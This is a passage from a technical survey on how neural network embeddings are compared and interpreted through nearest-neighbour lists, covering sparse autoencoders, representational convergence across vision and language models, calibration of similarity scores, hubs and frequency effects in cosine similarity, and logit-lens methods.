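Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so each input is represented by few features. Rotating the original space together with W and the directions dᵢ leaves the strengths and the reconstruction error unchanged, so the method does not depend on the original axes.

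In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. As with refusal, changing a direction inside a trained model changed its behaviour.

Differences between autoencoders trained on the same data cast doubt on whether these features are *the* units in which a model represents things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seeds. With 131,000 features, about 30 per cent were shared between seeds. The choice of features is therefore partly arbitrary, though less so than the coordinates that result from random starting vectors.

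*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in language models. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The difference between two averages, which is the same direction that Mean Projection removes, was among the best methods for detecting a concept. It requires labelled examples of that concept, whereas an autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for.

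## Comparisons between separately trained networks

Properties that depend on a network's random initialization should differ between training runs. The autoencoder comparison applied this test to features, and it also works for neighbours. Separately trained networks have unrelated axes and often different numbers of coordinates, so their vectors cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate. Their neighbour lists are comparable if both networks process the same inputs. If the lists agree, something the training runs shared, such as the data or the task, must have shaped them.

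Shared neighbour lists are evidence about what a representation contains, and that this content is not an accident of one training run. They do not prove that either network uses its neighbour relations. Two language models might both place rare words close together because rare words get few training updates, even if no prediction depends on that closeness. In the 2020 Wikipedia experiment, neighbour overlap predicted the disagreements of classifiers that do not compute neighbours.

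### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, images and texts are both shadows of the same world.

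The theoretical argument starts with networks trained, much like word2vec, to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. In the ideal case, the inner product of two embeddings equals the logarithm of how many times more often than chance the two observations co-occur, plus a constant. If every event had exactly one image and one description, images would co-occur at the same rates as their descriptions, so a network trained on images and one trained on descriptions would learn the same inner products. Real images and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", whose meaning is hard to photograph.

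Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. They computed the overlap between each image's ten nearest images and its caption's ten nearest captions for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest score. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten on average. They left open whether such a score means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

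They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Move each space so that its average lies at the origin, and let K and L be the two Gram matrices. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine between the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers. For the three invented words p, q and r before and after the stretch by 3, CKA is 0.81 and neighbour overlap is 0.67.

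In early trials, CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour lists partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also tried a hybrid measure that applies the CKA formula only to pairs that are neighbours in both spaces. The trend became clearer as they shortened the lists.

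### Scores that arise by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of this trend could come from the size of the models. Their argument concerns the score that two unrelated representations would get.

CKA should ideally be zero when two embedding spaces assign independent random vectors of d coordinates to the same n inputs. However, each coordinate of one space will correlate slightly with each coordinate of the other by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of these d² correlations, which can never cancel. For normally distributed coordinates, the result is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,024 coordinates and about 0.8 for 4,096. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the figure. A wider model can therefore score higher without resembling the other model any more closely.

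Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline, which does not depend on the number of coordinates. If the two spaces are unrelated, each of the ten items on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, which is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

Depth inflates both measures, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score arising by chance tends to be higher for the deeper models.

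Gröger and colleagues corrected for width and depth together with a permutation test:

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, using the same shuffle for all layers. Recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times. Sort the results together with the true score, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
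4. Report the calibrated score, (true score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the true score is below τ.

Shuffling leaves each space unchanged and destroys only the correspondence between them, so the threshold τ reflects the width and depth of the actual models. For example, if a raw CKA of 0.60 has a threshold of 0.50 and a raw neighbour overlap of 0.16 has a threshold of 0.02, the calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14. Calibration reduces the gap between the two measures from 0.44 to 0.06.

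They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that rotates one space onto the other and records the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues then checked whether the models also agree on how far away the neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs, and found no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which points are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations.

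A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than one of 0.86 but still above zero. Two kinds of model may also agree to a fair degree at every size, even if their agreement shows no trend with size. The calibration does show that raw CKA scores cannot support a claim of convergence when the models differ in size.

### Near against far, or relations against distances

The revised hypothesis resembles the 2017 claim that neighbourhoods matter more than exact positions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison behind the revised hypothesis changed two things at once. It compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. Either difference could explain why only one of the two trends survived calibration.

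They therefore set up a two-by-two design that varied whether links were local or global and whether the measure included distances.

| | Which items are linked | Which items are linked, and how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted in the same way |

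A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the overlap of two spaces is the share of these links that appear in both trees. In the three-word example, ranking pairs by cosine gives a tree with the links p–q and p–r. Stretching the second axis makes r, rather than q, the nearest neighbour of p, but the tree still has the same two links, so the overlap is 1.

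To bring in distances, You and colleagues multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two spaces, each measured relative to the typical long distance in its own space. (This τ is a setting for strictness and has nothing to do with the threshold above.) The smaller τ is, the more a mismatch costs.

| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one space | Share of neighbour overlap that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
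|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

They used 204 pairs again, from 12 language models and 17 vision models, and calibrated every score as Gröger and colleagues had. When distances were ignored, both overlaps were above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. As the demands on distance became stricter, both scores fell at nearly the same rate, partly because a smaller τ lowers every weight. The trend with model size also flattened at both scales, which is better evidence than the fall itself. Local and global agreement differed clearly only under very strict settings. At τ = 0.001, local agreement was still above chance for all 204 pairs, but global agreement was above chance for only 85.3 per cent of them. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7 per cent for local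 agreement and 40.2 per cent for global agreement. A similar pattern appeared in videos and their descriptions.

You et al. make a good case that exact distances converge much less than the choice of links. Their case that convergence extends to the global scale is weaker, because much of a spanning tree is local. The procedure that builds the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because the item has no other links when the procedure reaches that one. At most two items can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. The strong rank correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap (0.968 across the 204 pairs) is therefore unsurprising. The few long links that connect distant groups would be a better test of global convergence, but the overall score gives them no extra weight.

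### Larger samples

In a sample of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are about the nearest one per cent. Many items have no close match in the sample, so two models may agree on the ten nearest simply because there are no better candidates.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions, with those in the language model OpenLLaMA. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between the models' ten-neighbour lists fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both models' neighbours were closer in the larger collection, but the models shared fewer of them. For a picture of a car, for instance, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption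 that names the same make.

The overlap among the nearest one per cent of items barely changed, but one per cent of 15 million is 150,000 items. Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but not on which items are closest within them. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement reported by Gröger and colleagues falls entirely within this coarse range. In their view, the agreement that survived calibration and the agreement that disappeared both reflect the same broad overlap.

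Pairs of the same kind, such as two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself does not cause the drop. A list of ten nearest neighbours in the 25,097-word vocabulary of Zhou and colleagues covers 0.04 per cent of the words, which is far finer than the level at which images and texts agree. For word vectors, however, the relevant comparisons are between text models, where the overlap seems to persist.

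Koepke and colleagues also measured agreement in the ranking of all distances, using ImageNet photographs with long captions. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent as high as agreement between two vision models. For CKA, which a few dominant directions largely determine, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent. When the researchers kept only the top three directions of each space, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Because a ranking leaves out exact distances, these results show that the finer relations differ too, and that the contrast between relations and distances is not the whole explanation.

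It is also uncertain whether agreement still grows as language models improve. With the original Wikipedia captions, Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to the captions. It compared 21 language models with a newer vision network. The correlation between neighbour overlap and the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. Calibration did not change the higher figure. Overlap had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test. These samples again had 1,024 items and lists of ten neighbours, so the result concerns the coarse level.

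Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, neighbour overlaps between vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, had a lower overlap between its own image and text vectors than some pairs of models that had never been trained together. A model can evidently match images with texts without having especially similar neighbour lists for the two.

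The training method also has a large effect on alignment. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million parameters, trained to predict embeddings instead of words, scored 0.184 for alignment with vision, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. High alignment therefore does not generally indicate a capable language model. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, that the data cause this misalignment, and that scale will not remove it. They also report that combined vision-language models fail less often when their two parts are better aligned.

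### Relative representations

A stronger test than comparing lists is to train a classifier on one network's vectors and run it on another's. This normally fails, because coordinate 17 means something different in each space. Luca Moschella and colleagues found a way round the problem in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosines with them:

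r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ))

Here a₁ to aₘ are the anchors' vectors in the same space as x. The seventeenth number is the similarity to anchor 17 in every network, whatever the network's axes or number of coordinates. If two networks place inputs in similar relative positions, a classifier trained on these numbers from one network can work on those from the other without further training. Huh and colleagues cite a case in which the first half of a system was trained on English and the second half on French.

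With p and q as anchors, the word r has the relative representation (0.83, 0.47), and rotating the space leaves this unchanged. Stretching the second axis by 3 changes it to (0.97, 0.72), and a classifier trained on the original numbers might then misclassify r. Successful transfer between two networks is therefore evidence that they differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale, at least in ways that matter for the task.

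This result is weaker evidence that neighbour lists carry the information models use. Most anchors are far from any given input, and the cosines to distant anchors count as much as the cosines to close ones. With enough anchors, the cosines determine the direction of every vector, just like the distances to 10,000 words in the 2019 experiments. The classifier uses relative positions because it receives nothing else, but this does not show that the original networks use them.

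*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compared this method with one based on neighbour graphs. The task was to match 1,000 photographs, embedded with DINOv2, to their captions, embedded with a small text encoder. With 100 anchors, relative representations ranked the right caption first for 13.4 per cent of the images, and rotating one space onto the other did so for 12.1 per cent. The anchors seem to come from the same 1,000 pairs, so up to ten percentage points of either score could come from the 100 pairs supplied as anchors.

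The graph method linked each item to its 15 nearest neighbours and computed the main patterns of variation across each graph, from broad regions down to finer groups. It succeeded for only 2.2 per cent of the images. The two graphs had a similar amount of structure at each scale, but their patterns did not correspond. As with node2vec, the conversion method may have contributed to the poor score, as well as the graph. Sarkar reports results from a single random seed.

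### Shared geometry in token embeddings

Modern language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begin by looking up a vector for each one. These token embeddings are the closest counterpart to word2vec's vectors. Models also have output embeddings, which they use to score each token as a possible continuation. Some models use the same table of vectors for both, and others learn two separate tables.

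In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model they computed the cosine between every pair of vectors for 20,000 tokens, then correlated these cosines between models. Most correlations within a family were high, even though the models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates.

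One exception is the larger Llama 3 models, which learn separate input and output tables. Only their output embeddings agreed well with those of other models. These models still process text well, so their later layers can evidently work with an arrangement of input tokens that related models don't share. The Gemma 2 models also agreed poorly with other models, for reasons that Lee and colleagues could not determine.

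Their local comparison kept more than neighbour lists do. They approximated each token's vector e by a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours:

e ≈ Σ wⱼeⱼ, with Σ wⱼ = 1

Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging the space doesn't change the weights. Two models get similar weights for a token only if they largely agree on its neighbours and on where it lies among them. The weights were very similar for most tokens. A few tokens had a similarity of zero, possibly because they rarely occur in the training text and their vectors are still close to their random starting values.

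Models in the same family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so some agreement between them is expected. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models across five families. The output embeddings of models from different families showed substantial global similarity, with an average CKA of 0.64 for 1,456 common words. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for the chance baseline, so embedding width does not explain this figure.

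### Carrying directions from one model to another

Murphy and Brostow's main experiments come closer to testing use, because they change a model's internal vectors and record what happens to its output. For each word t, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Let J be the average effect of a small change at this layer on the final layer, and uₜ the word's output embedding. The direction is

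vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

and adding a small vector δ at that layer changes the score of word t by about vₜ·δ. Pushing the model towards a word s means adding a multiple of vₛ, so the side effect on word t is proportional to vₜ·vₛ. The Gram matrix of these vectors thus has a direct meaning for behaviour. A push towards *dog* should raise *puppy* more than *carburetor*, by amounts that the matrix predicts.

The researchers fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. They then compared the carried vectors' side effects on 2,499 further words with those of the receiving model's own vectors. At middle depth, the rank correlation was 0.78 for the rotation, 0.85 for the best linear map, and about zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. The rotation did nearly as well as the best linear map, although earlier theory had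 shown that many different linear maps could in principle relate two models.

The method also worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the *elephant* and *dog* vectors in language models, rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures, and added it to one half of an image showing two dogs. Across such tests, the model named the new object in that half 92 per cent of the time. Transfer was much weaker for image classifiers trained without text. A rotated vector raised the score of the intended class by 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own vector did, and about two thirds of that rise was shared with closely related classes.

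These results show that separately trained models have similar directions with similar effects. They aren't evidence for neighbours over directions, because a rotation preserves both. The side effects also covered the whole range of words, most of them far from the target.

In one comparison, separately trained networks agreed to some extent on which inputs are alike, but not on how changes in their internal vectors affect the output. The neighbour lists of DINOv2, a vision network, agree with those of language models on a small sample. DINOv2 has no output classes of its own, so Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier on top. They then computed the direction that promotes each class and compared the neighbour lists of these directions with those from language models. For DINOv2 and its successor the overlap was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they got with randomised layers.

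## How to read a representation through its neighbours

Neighbour lists are the usual way to find out what an embedding stands for, but they are easy to misread. A neighbour may vanish when someone trains the model again, or it may be on the list for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. A careful reading takes six steps:

1. Choose the reference items in which to look for neighbours. The search can return nothing else.
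2. Choose a measure of similarity, usually the cosine, and the number of neighbours, k.
3. List the k nearest items together with their similarities, since even an isolated item has a nearest neighbour.
4. Train the model again from several random starts and see which neighbours recur.
5. Compare the number that recur with the number expected by chance, for instance by shuffling the items, as in the permutation test for comparing networks.
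6. Write down what the recurring neighbours seem to have in common. Then change that property in the vectors of the finished model and see whether its output changes.

Most researchers cannot afford to retrain a large language model, but they can at least repeat the neighbour search with a different sample of reference items.

The choice of similarity measure and the number of neighbours, k, sometimes matter little. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* reports comparable results for cosine similarity and three other measures, and GloVe's neighbour lists were about as stable with ten neighbours as with a hundred. Word2vec was more sensitive to k, and its rarer words had more stable lists when k was larger.

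The definition of context used in training can matter much more. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, gave each word a separate vector for each grammatical relation, so a noun has one vector as the subject of a verb and another as its object. They compared the ten nearest neighbours of the same word in different relations, among 2,000 shared words. The Jaccard overlap, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.05 to 0.09, or between one and two shared words out of ten. Broader similarity rankings agreed better. A word therefore has no single correct neighbour list, even within one body of text.

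### Zucchini and cibber

The three skip-gram runs that Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier compared show what the procedure can reveal about a fairly common word, *zucchini*, which occurs 245 times in their news text.

| On how many of the three lists | Neighbours of *zucchini* |
|---|---|
| Three | eggplant, celery, roasted, oregano, sauce, garlic, sorbet |
| Two | thyme, pancetta |
| One | broth, pesto, escarole, pepperoncini, cucumber |

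Chance can't explain the seven shared words in the first row. If the other two lists were each ten random words from a vocabulary of 100,000, the probability that a given word on the first list would appear on both is about one in 100 million. But random lists are a weak baseline, and beating them doesn't show what the seven words have in common.

The vectors seem to reflect recipes and menus more than botany. *Sorbet* and *roasted* are on all three lists, while *cucumber*, a botanical relative of zucchini, is on only one, so "vegetables" doesn't describe the neighbours that well. The emphasis on cooking is plausible for vectors trained with a context window of eight words, since wide windows tend to group words by topic.

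*Cibber* occurs four times, as the name of a singer in two articles about a musical performance. Its ten neighbours include *specatators* (a misspelling), *lutzinger*, *snapping* and *overnight*, which have no obvious connection. Four occurrences with eight words on either side give at most 64 context words per pass through the text, compared with up to 3,920 for *zucchini*. The random starting vector and a few chance context words can therefore strongly influence *cibber*'s final position.

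A rare term can still have a meaningful list of neighbours. *1976_ferrari* occurs only ten times, yet all its neighbours are other racing cars from the 1970s and early 1980s, probably because the text mentions these cars in nearly identical contexts. The similarities in step 3 distinguish the two cases, since they are very low for *cibber* and very high for *1976_ferrari*.

A reader can also check whether an item's neighbours are close to one another. The second-order embeddings, which node2vec builds from the neighbour graph alone, test this indirectly. Nine of the ten neighbours of *1976_ferrari* are also on its second-order list, while none of *cibber*'s are on its own. For *zucchini*, only *oregano* remains from the first run's list, but new neighbours such as *coriander*, *scallions* and *cumin* are also cooking ingredients, so counting identical words can understate how well two lists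 agree.

### Lists that change between runs

In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) measured how often repeated training gives a word the same nearest neighbour. They trained skip-gram three times on phrases from English fiction published between 1900 and 1904, and did the same for 2005 to 2009. After ten passes through the text, all three runs agreed on the closest neighbour for 40 per cent of the words in the older collection and 57 per cent in the newer one, which was over 30 times as large. After a single pass, the figure for the older collection was 11 per cent.

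Common words had this problem too. *Romantic* was more frequent than about 94 per cent of the words in the older collection, but its closest neighbour was *lazzaroni* (a historical term for the poor of Naples) in one run, *fanciful* in another and *melancholies* in the third. Some disagreements were harmless because a reader would draw the same conclusion from either neighbour, as with *guess*, whose closest neighbour was *reckon* in two runs and *suppose* in the other.

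The randomness comes from the starting vectors and from the order in which the program processes the examples. Fixing both makes the lists repeatable but no more trustworthy, because it only replaces a random distortion with a fixed one, as Hellrich and Hahn point out. Methods that factorise a table of word counts have no such randomness. In Hellrich and Hahn's early tests, however, the one they tried scored about ten points lower than skip-gram on matching human similarity ratings, so stable lists aren't necessarily better.

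The word *international* shows the same instability in longer lists. In three word2vec runs on arts articles from the *New York Times*, its ten-neighbour lists overlapped by 40 per cent on average, and only *metropolitan* and *national* appeared in all three. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* also reports average overlaps across many pairs of embedding spaces, from 22 per cent for punctuation marks to 47 per cent for numerals. Those pairs include spaces built from different texts and with different algorithms, so the averages reflect differences in usage as well as random variation.

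In that study, frequency alone explained less than one per cent of the variation in stability. This may not contradict the example of *cibber*, because the analysis covered only the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of its text collections, which probably excludes most very rare words.

Training a downstream model can change its word vectors, which puts earlier neighbour lists out of date. A part-of-speech tagger in the same study was right 95.5 per cent of the time when it could adjust its word vectors and 85.0 per cent when it couldn't. It moved the vectors of less stable words further than those of more stable ones. Neighbour lists meant to show what a finished model contains should therefore come from its own vectors, not the ones it started with.

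### Hubs

If we list the ten nearest neighbours of every item, the average item appears on ten lists, but a few may appear on hundreds. These few items are called hubs, and they often have little in common with the items whose lists they appear on.

Simple geometry explains much of this. Let m be the average of all the points and V their average squared distance from m. The average squared distance from all the points to a particular point h is then

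V + |h − m|²

so a point near the centre is closer, on average, to everything. In a space with few dimensions this matters little, because most points have some much closer neighbour. In many dimensions it can decide the ranking. Suppose there are 10,000 points with 300 independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1. Two typical points are about √600, or 24.5, apart, and few pairs are much closer than that. A point exactly at the centre is only about √300, or 17.3, from a typical point, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost all of them.

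Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the output embeddings of all tokens by straight-line distance and counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. Most of the top hubs were junk, such as long strings of spaces in Pythia and the placeholder *madeupword0000* in OPT. Four of the five models still had many hubs when the vectors were scaled to length 1, which gives the same ranking as the cosine. Hubs also appeared when they compared 50,000 short text fragments by their hidden states, and certain fragments were neighbours of others with unrelated meanings.

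A researcher can detect hubs by counting how many neighbour lists each reference item appears on. An item that appears on hundreds of lists gives little information about any one of them. For such comparisons, Nielsen and colleagues recommend hubness reduction, which generally means correcting an item's similarity scores for how close it is to everything else.

### Frequent words

Word frequency affects cosines even when meaning stays the same. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors and counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine passed 0.8, a threshold they had tuned on training examples. Among the most frequent tenth of the words,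 the experts judged 54 per cent of the pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25 per cent passed the threshold.

Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, but frequency still mattered after the researchers controlled for that. They attribute this to the vectors of a frequent word spreading over a larger region. For each of 39,621 words, they found the smallest ball that contains the vectors of ten occurrences, and its radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

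In two dimensions, a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance D from the origin covers an angle of

2 arcsin(r/D)

With D = 10, increasing the ball's radius from 1 to 3 widens the angle it spans from 11.5 to 34.9 degrees and lowers the minimum possible cosine between two vectors in it from 0.98 to 0.82. How often these lower cosines occur depends on how the vectors are distributed inside the ball, which the geometric argument doesn't determine.

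A simple correction for word frequency doesn't help much. When the researchers added frequency to a regression predicting human similarity ratings from cosines, the explained variation rose from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. Comparing words of similar frequency is safer, because a neighbour list can leave out a frequent word whose meaning is just as close as that of a rarer word on the list.

### Cosines that training leaves open

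Some linear maps reorder nearest neighbours without changing a model's predictions, which is a problem for anyone who interprets a representation by reading lists of neighbours. Steck and colleagues studied this problem in recommender systems, where the inner product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts the user's interest in that item. Doubling one coordinate of every item vector and halving the same coordinate of every user vector changes the cosines between items but none of the predictions.

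If such a model has as many coordinates as items, one choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable scalings of one trained model gave very different cosines between items.

Step 4 may not reveal this problem. If the training program always arrives at the same scaling, repeated runs will produce the same neighbours even though the predictions don't require them. Steck and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, comparing users by their predicted interest in all the items, since rescaling doesn't affect the predictions. Penalising the size of the user and item vectors separately does make the cosines unique, but it is an open question whether the resulting values are the best measure of meaning.

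In transformers, a few outlier coordinates can have a similar effect on cosines, so it is worth checking whether a neighbour list changes when all coordinates are rescaled to the same variance.

### Detecting changes of meaning

Comparing a word's neighbour lists works well for testing whether people use the word differently in two bodies of text. The older method trains a separate embedding space on each, rotates one space onto the other and measures how far each word has moved. But it chooses the rotation that brings each word's two vectors as close together as possible overall, including the vectors of words whose use has changed. This may hide part of their change and push the vectors of unchanged words apart.

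Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, compare a word's neighbours in two embedding spaces without rotating one space to match the other. They list the word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in each space and count the words on both lists. The fewer words the lists share, the higher the word ranks as a candidate for change in usage.

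In tweets by celebrities, *dam* was among the ten words whose use differed most between younger and older authors. Its neighbours included *damm*, *mannnn* and *huh* for the younger group, and *basin*, *river* and *reservoir* for the older group. Between English fiction from 1900 and from 1990, the ten words that differed most included *gay*, *check* and *major*, which earlier research had identified as words whose meaning had changed. The neighbour lists also show how a word's use changed. With the rotation method, a word can move together with most of its neighbours, in which case its neighbour lists don't explain the movement.

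In every comparison Gonen and colleagues made, their neighbour-list method ranked changed words more consistently across retrained embeddings than the rotation method did. It needed at least about 250 neighbours per word to do so reliably. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. On one set of German words, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.86 for neighbour lists and 0.80 for rotation. On another, it was 0.59 for neighbour lists and 0.81 for rotation. Each set has only about 20 words, so chance could account for either difference.

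A word can appear to have changed meaning only because its nearest neighbours vary between training runs. Hellrich and Hahn trained three times on the 1900–1904 text and looked at 21 English words that researchers had reported as changing meaning during the twentieth century. For at least 11 of them, the closest neighbour was not the same in all three runs. Using lists of 1,000 neighbours reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Another safeguard would be to compare a word's neighbour overlap between the two texts with its overlap between two training runs on the same text, and to count the word as changed only if the first is clearly lower.

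### Reading the hidden states of language models

Researchers also use nearest neighbours to interpret the hidden states of language models. The logit lens ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by the inner product between a hidden state, taken from any layer, and each token's output embedding. The related embedding lens ranks them by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each token's input embedding. Both methods can return only single tokens, which are often fragments of words.

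In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary with words in context. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored hidden states for the captions' words at eight layers. They searched this collection for the nearest neighbours of other hidden states. For a patch of an image that shows a clock tower, the nearest neighbour might be the word *clocks* in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

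They tested this on 15 vision-language models, in which a small network converts each patch of an image into a vector that a language model can process. GPT-5 received the image and the top five words for a patch. It labelled the patch interpretable if at least one word named something in the patch, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image.

| Method | Reference items | Interpretable patches, average over models and layers |
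|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output embeddings of tokens | 24% |
| Embedding lens | Input embeddings of tokens | 32% |
| LatentLens | Words in captions, at eight layers | 68% |

On 1,020 examples, GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the scoring rule is generous, because it allows five attempts and accepts objects from anywhere in the image. The choice of reference items also favours LatentLens, because captions are mostly words for visible things, while a model's vocabulary includes many fragments and punctuation marks. A caption word is therefore more likely to match a picture by accident. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may influence the judgements. Repeating the test with words retrieved for a different image would show how many matches are accidental.

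The size of the collection mattered little. In three of the models, using one per cent of the stored states made 67 per cent of the patches interpretable, compared with 72 per cent for the full collection. The choice of layer mattered more, because patches entering the language model were often closest to text from its middle layers, such as the eighth or sixteenth. The researchers found no systematic evidence that outlier coordinates caused this. In two larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, the method made only 33 to 35 per cent of the patches interpretable.

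The logit lens is also limited because it shows what the model might produce next, which is not necessarily what a hidden state represents. On a patch containing the printed word *couch*, LatentLens returned *couch*, while the logit lens returned *potato*.

Hubs affect the logit lens as well. At the last layer, its ranking is the one the model uses to predict the next token. Nielsen and colleagues found that in every model they tested, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of 50,000 text fragments. The most common hubs were tokens such as *the*, *and* and the comma. These hubs are useful for prediction. On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39 per cent of the time when it was a hub and 28 per cent when it wasn't. But hubs reveal little about how one hidden state differs from another.

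Trained lenses first pass the hidden state through a learned map to correct for differences between layers. The map's parameter count grows with the square of the model's width, and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had applied trained lenses only to models of up to 20 billion parameters. The paper's version trains up to 98.4 per cent fewer parameters. Training a lens doesn't necessarily make the words it produces more descriptive, though. When Krojer and colleagues tried an earlier trained lens on image patches, it did no better than the plain logit lens.

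### What the lists leave out

A neighbour list shows which items are close but not which property makes them close. The neighbours of *zucchini* would fit several descriptions, such as ingredients, Italian cooking and words from the food pages. Comparing the ranks of reference items that fit some descriptions but not others can narrow the options. If botany mattered most, *cucumber* should rank above *sorbet*, and if cooking did, a vegetable that people rarely cook should rank low.

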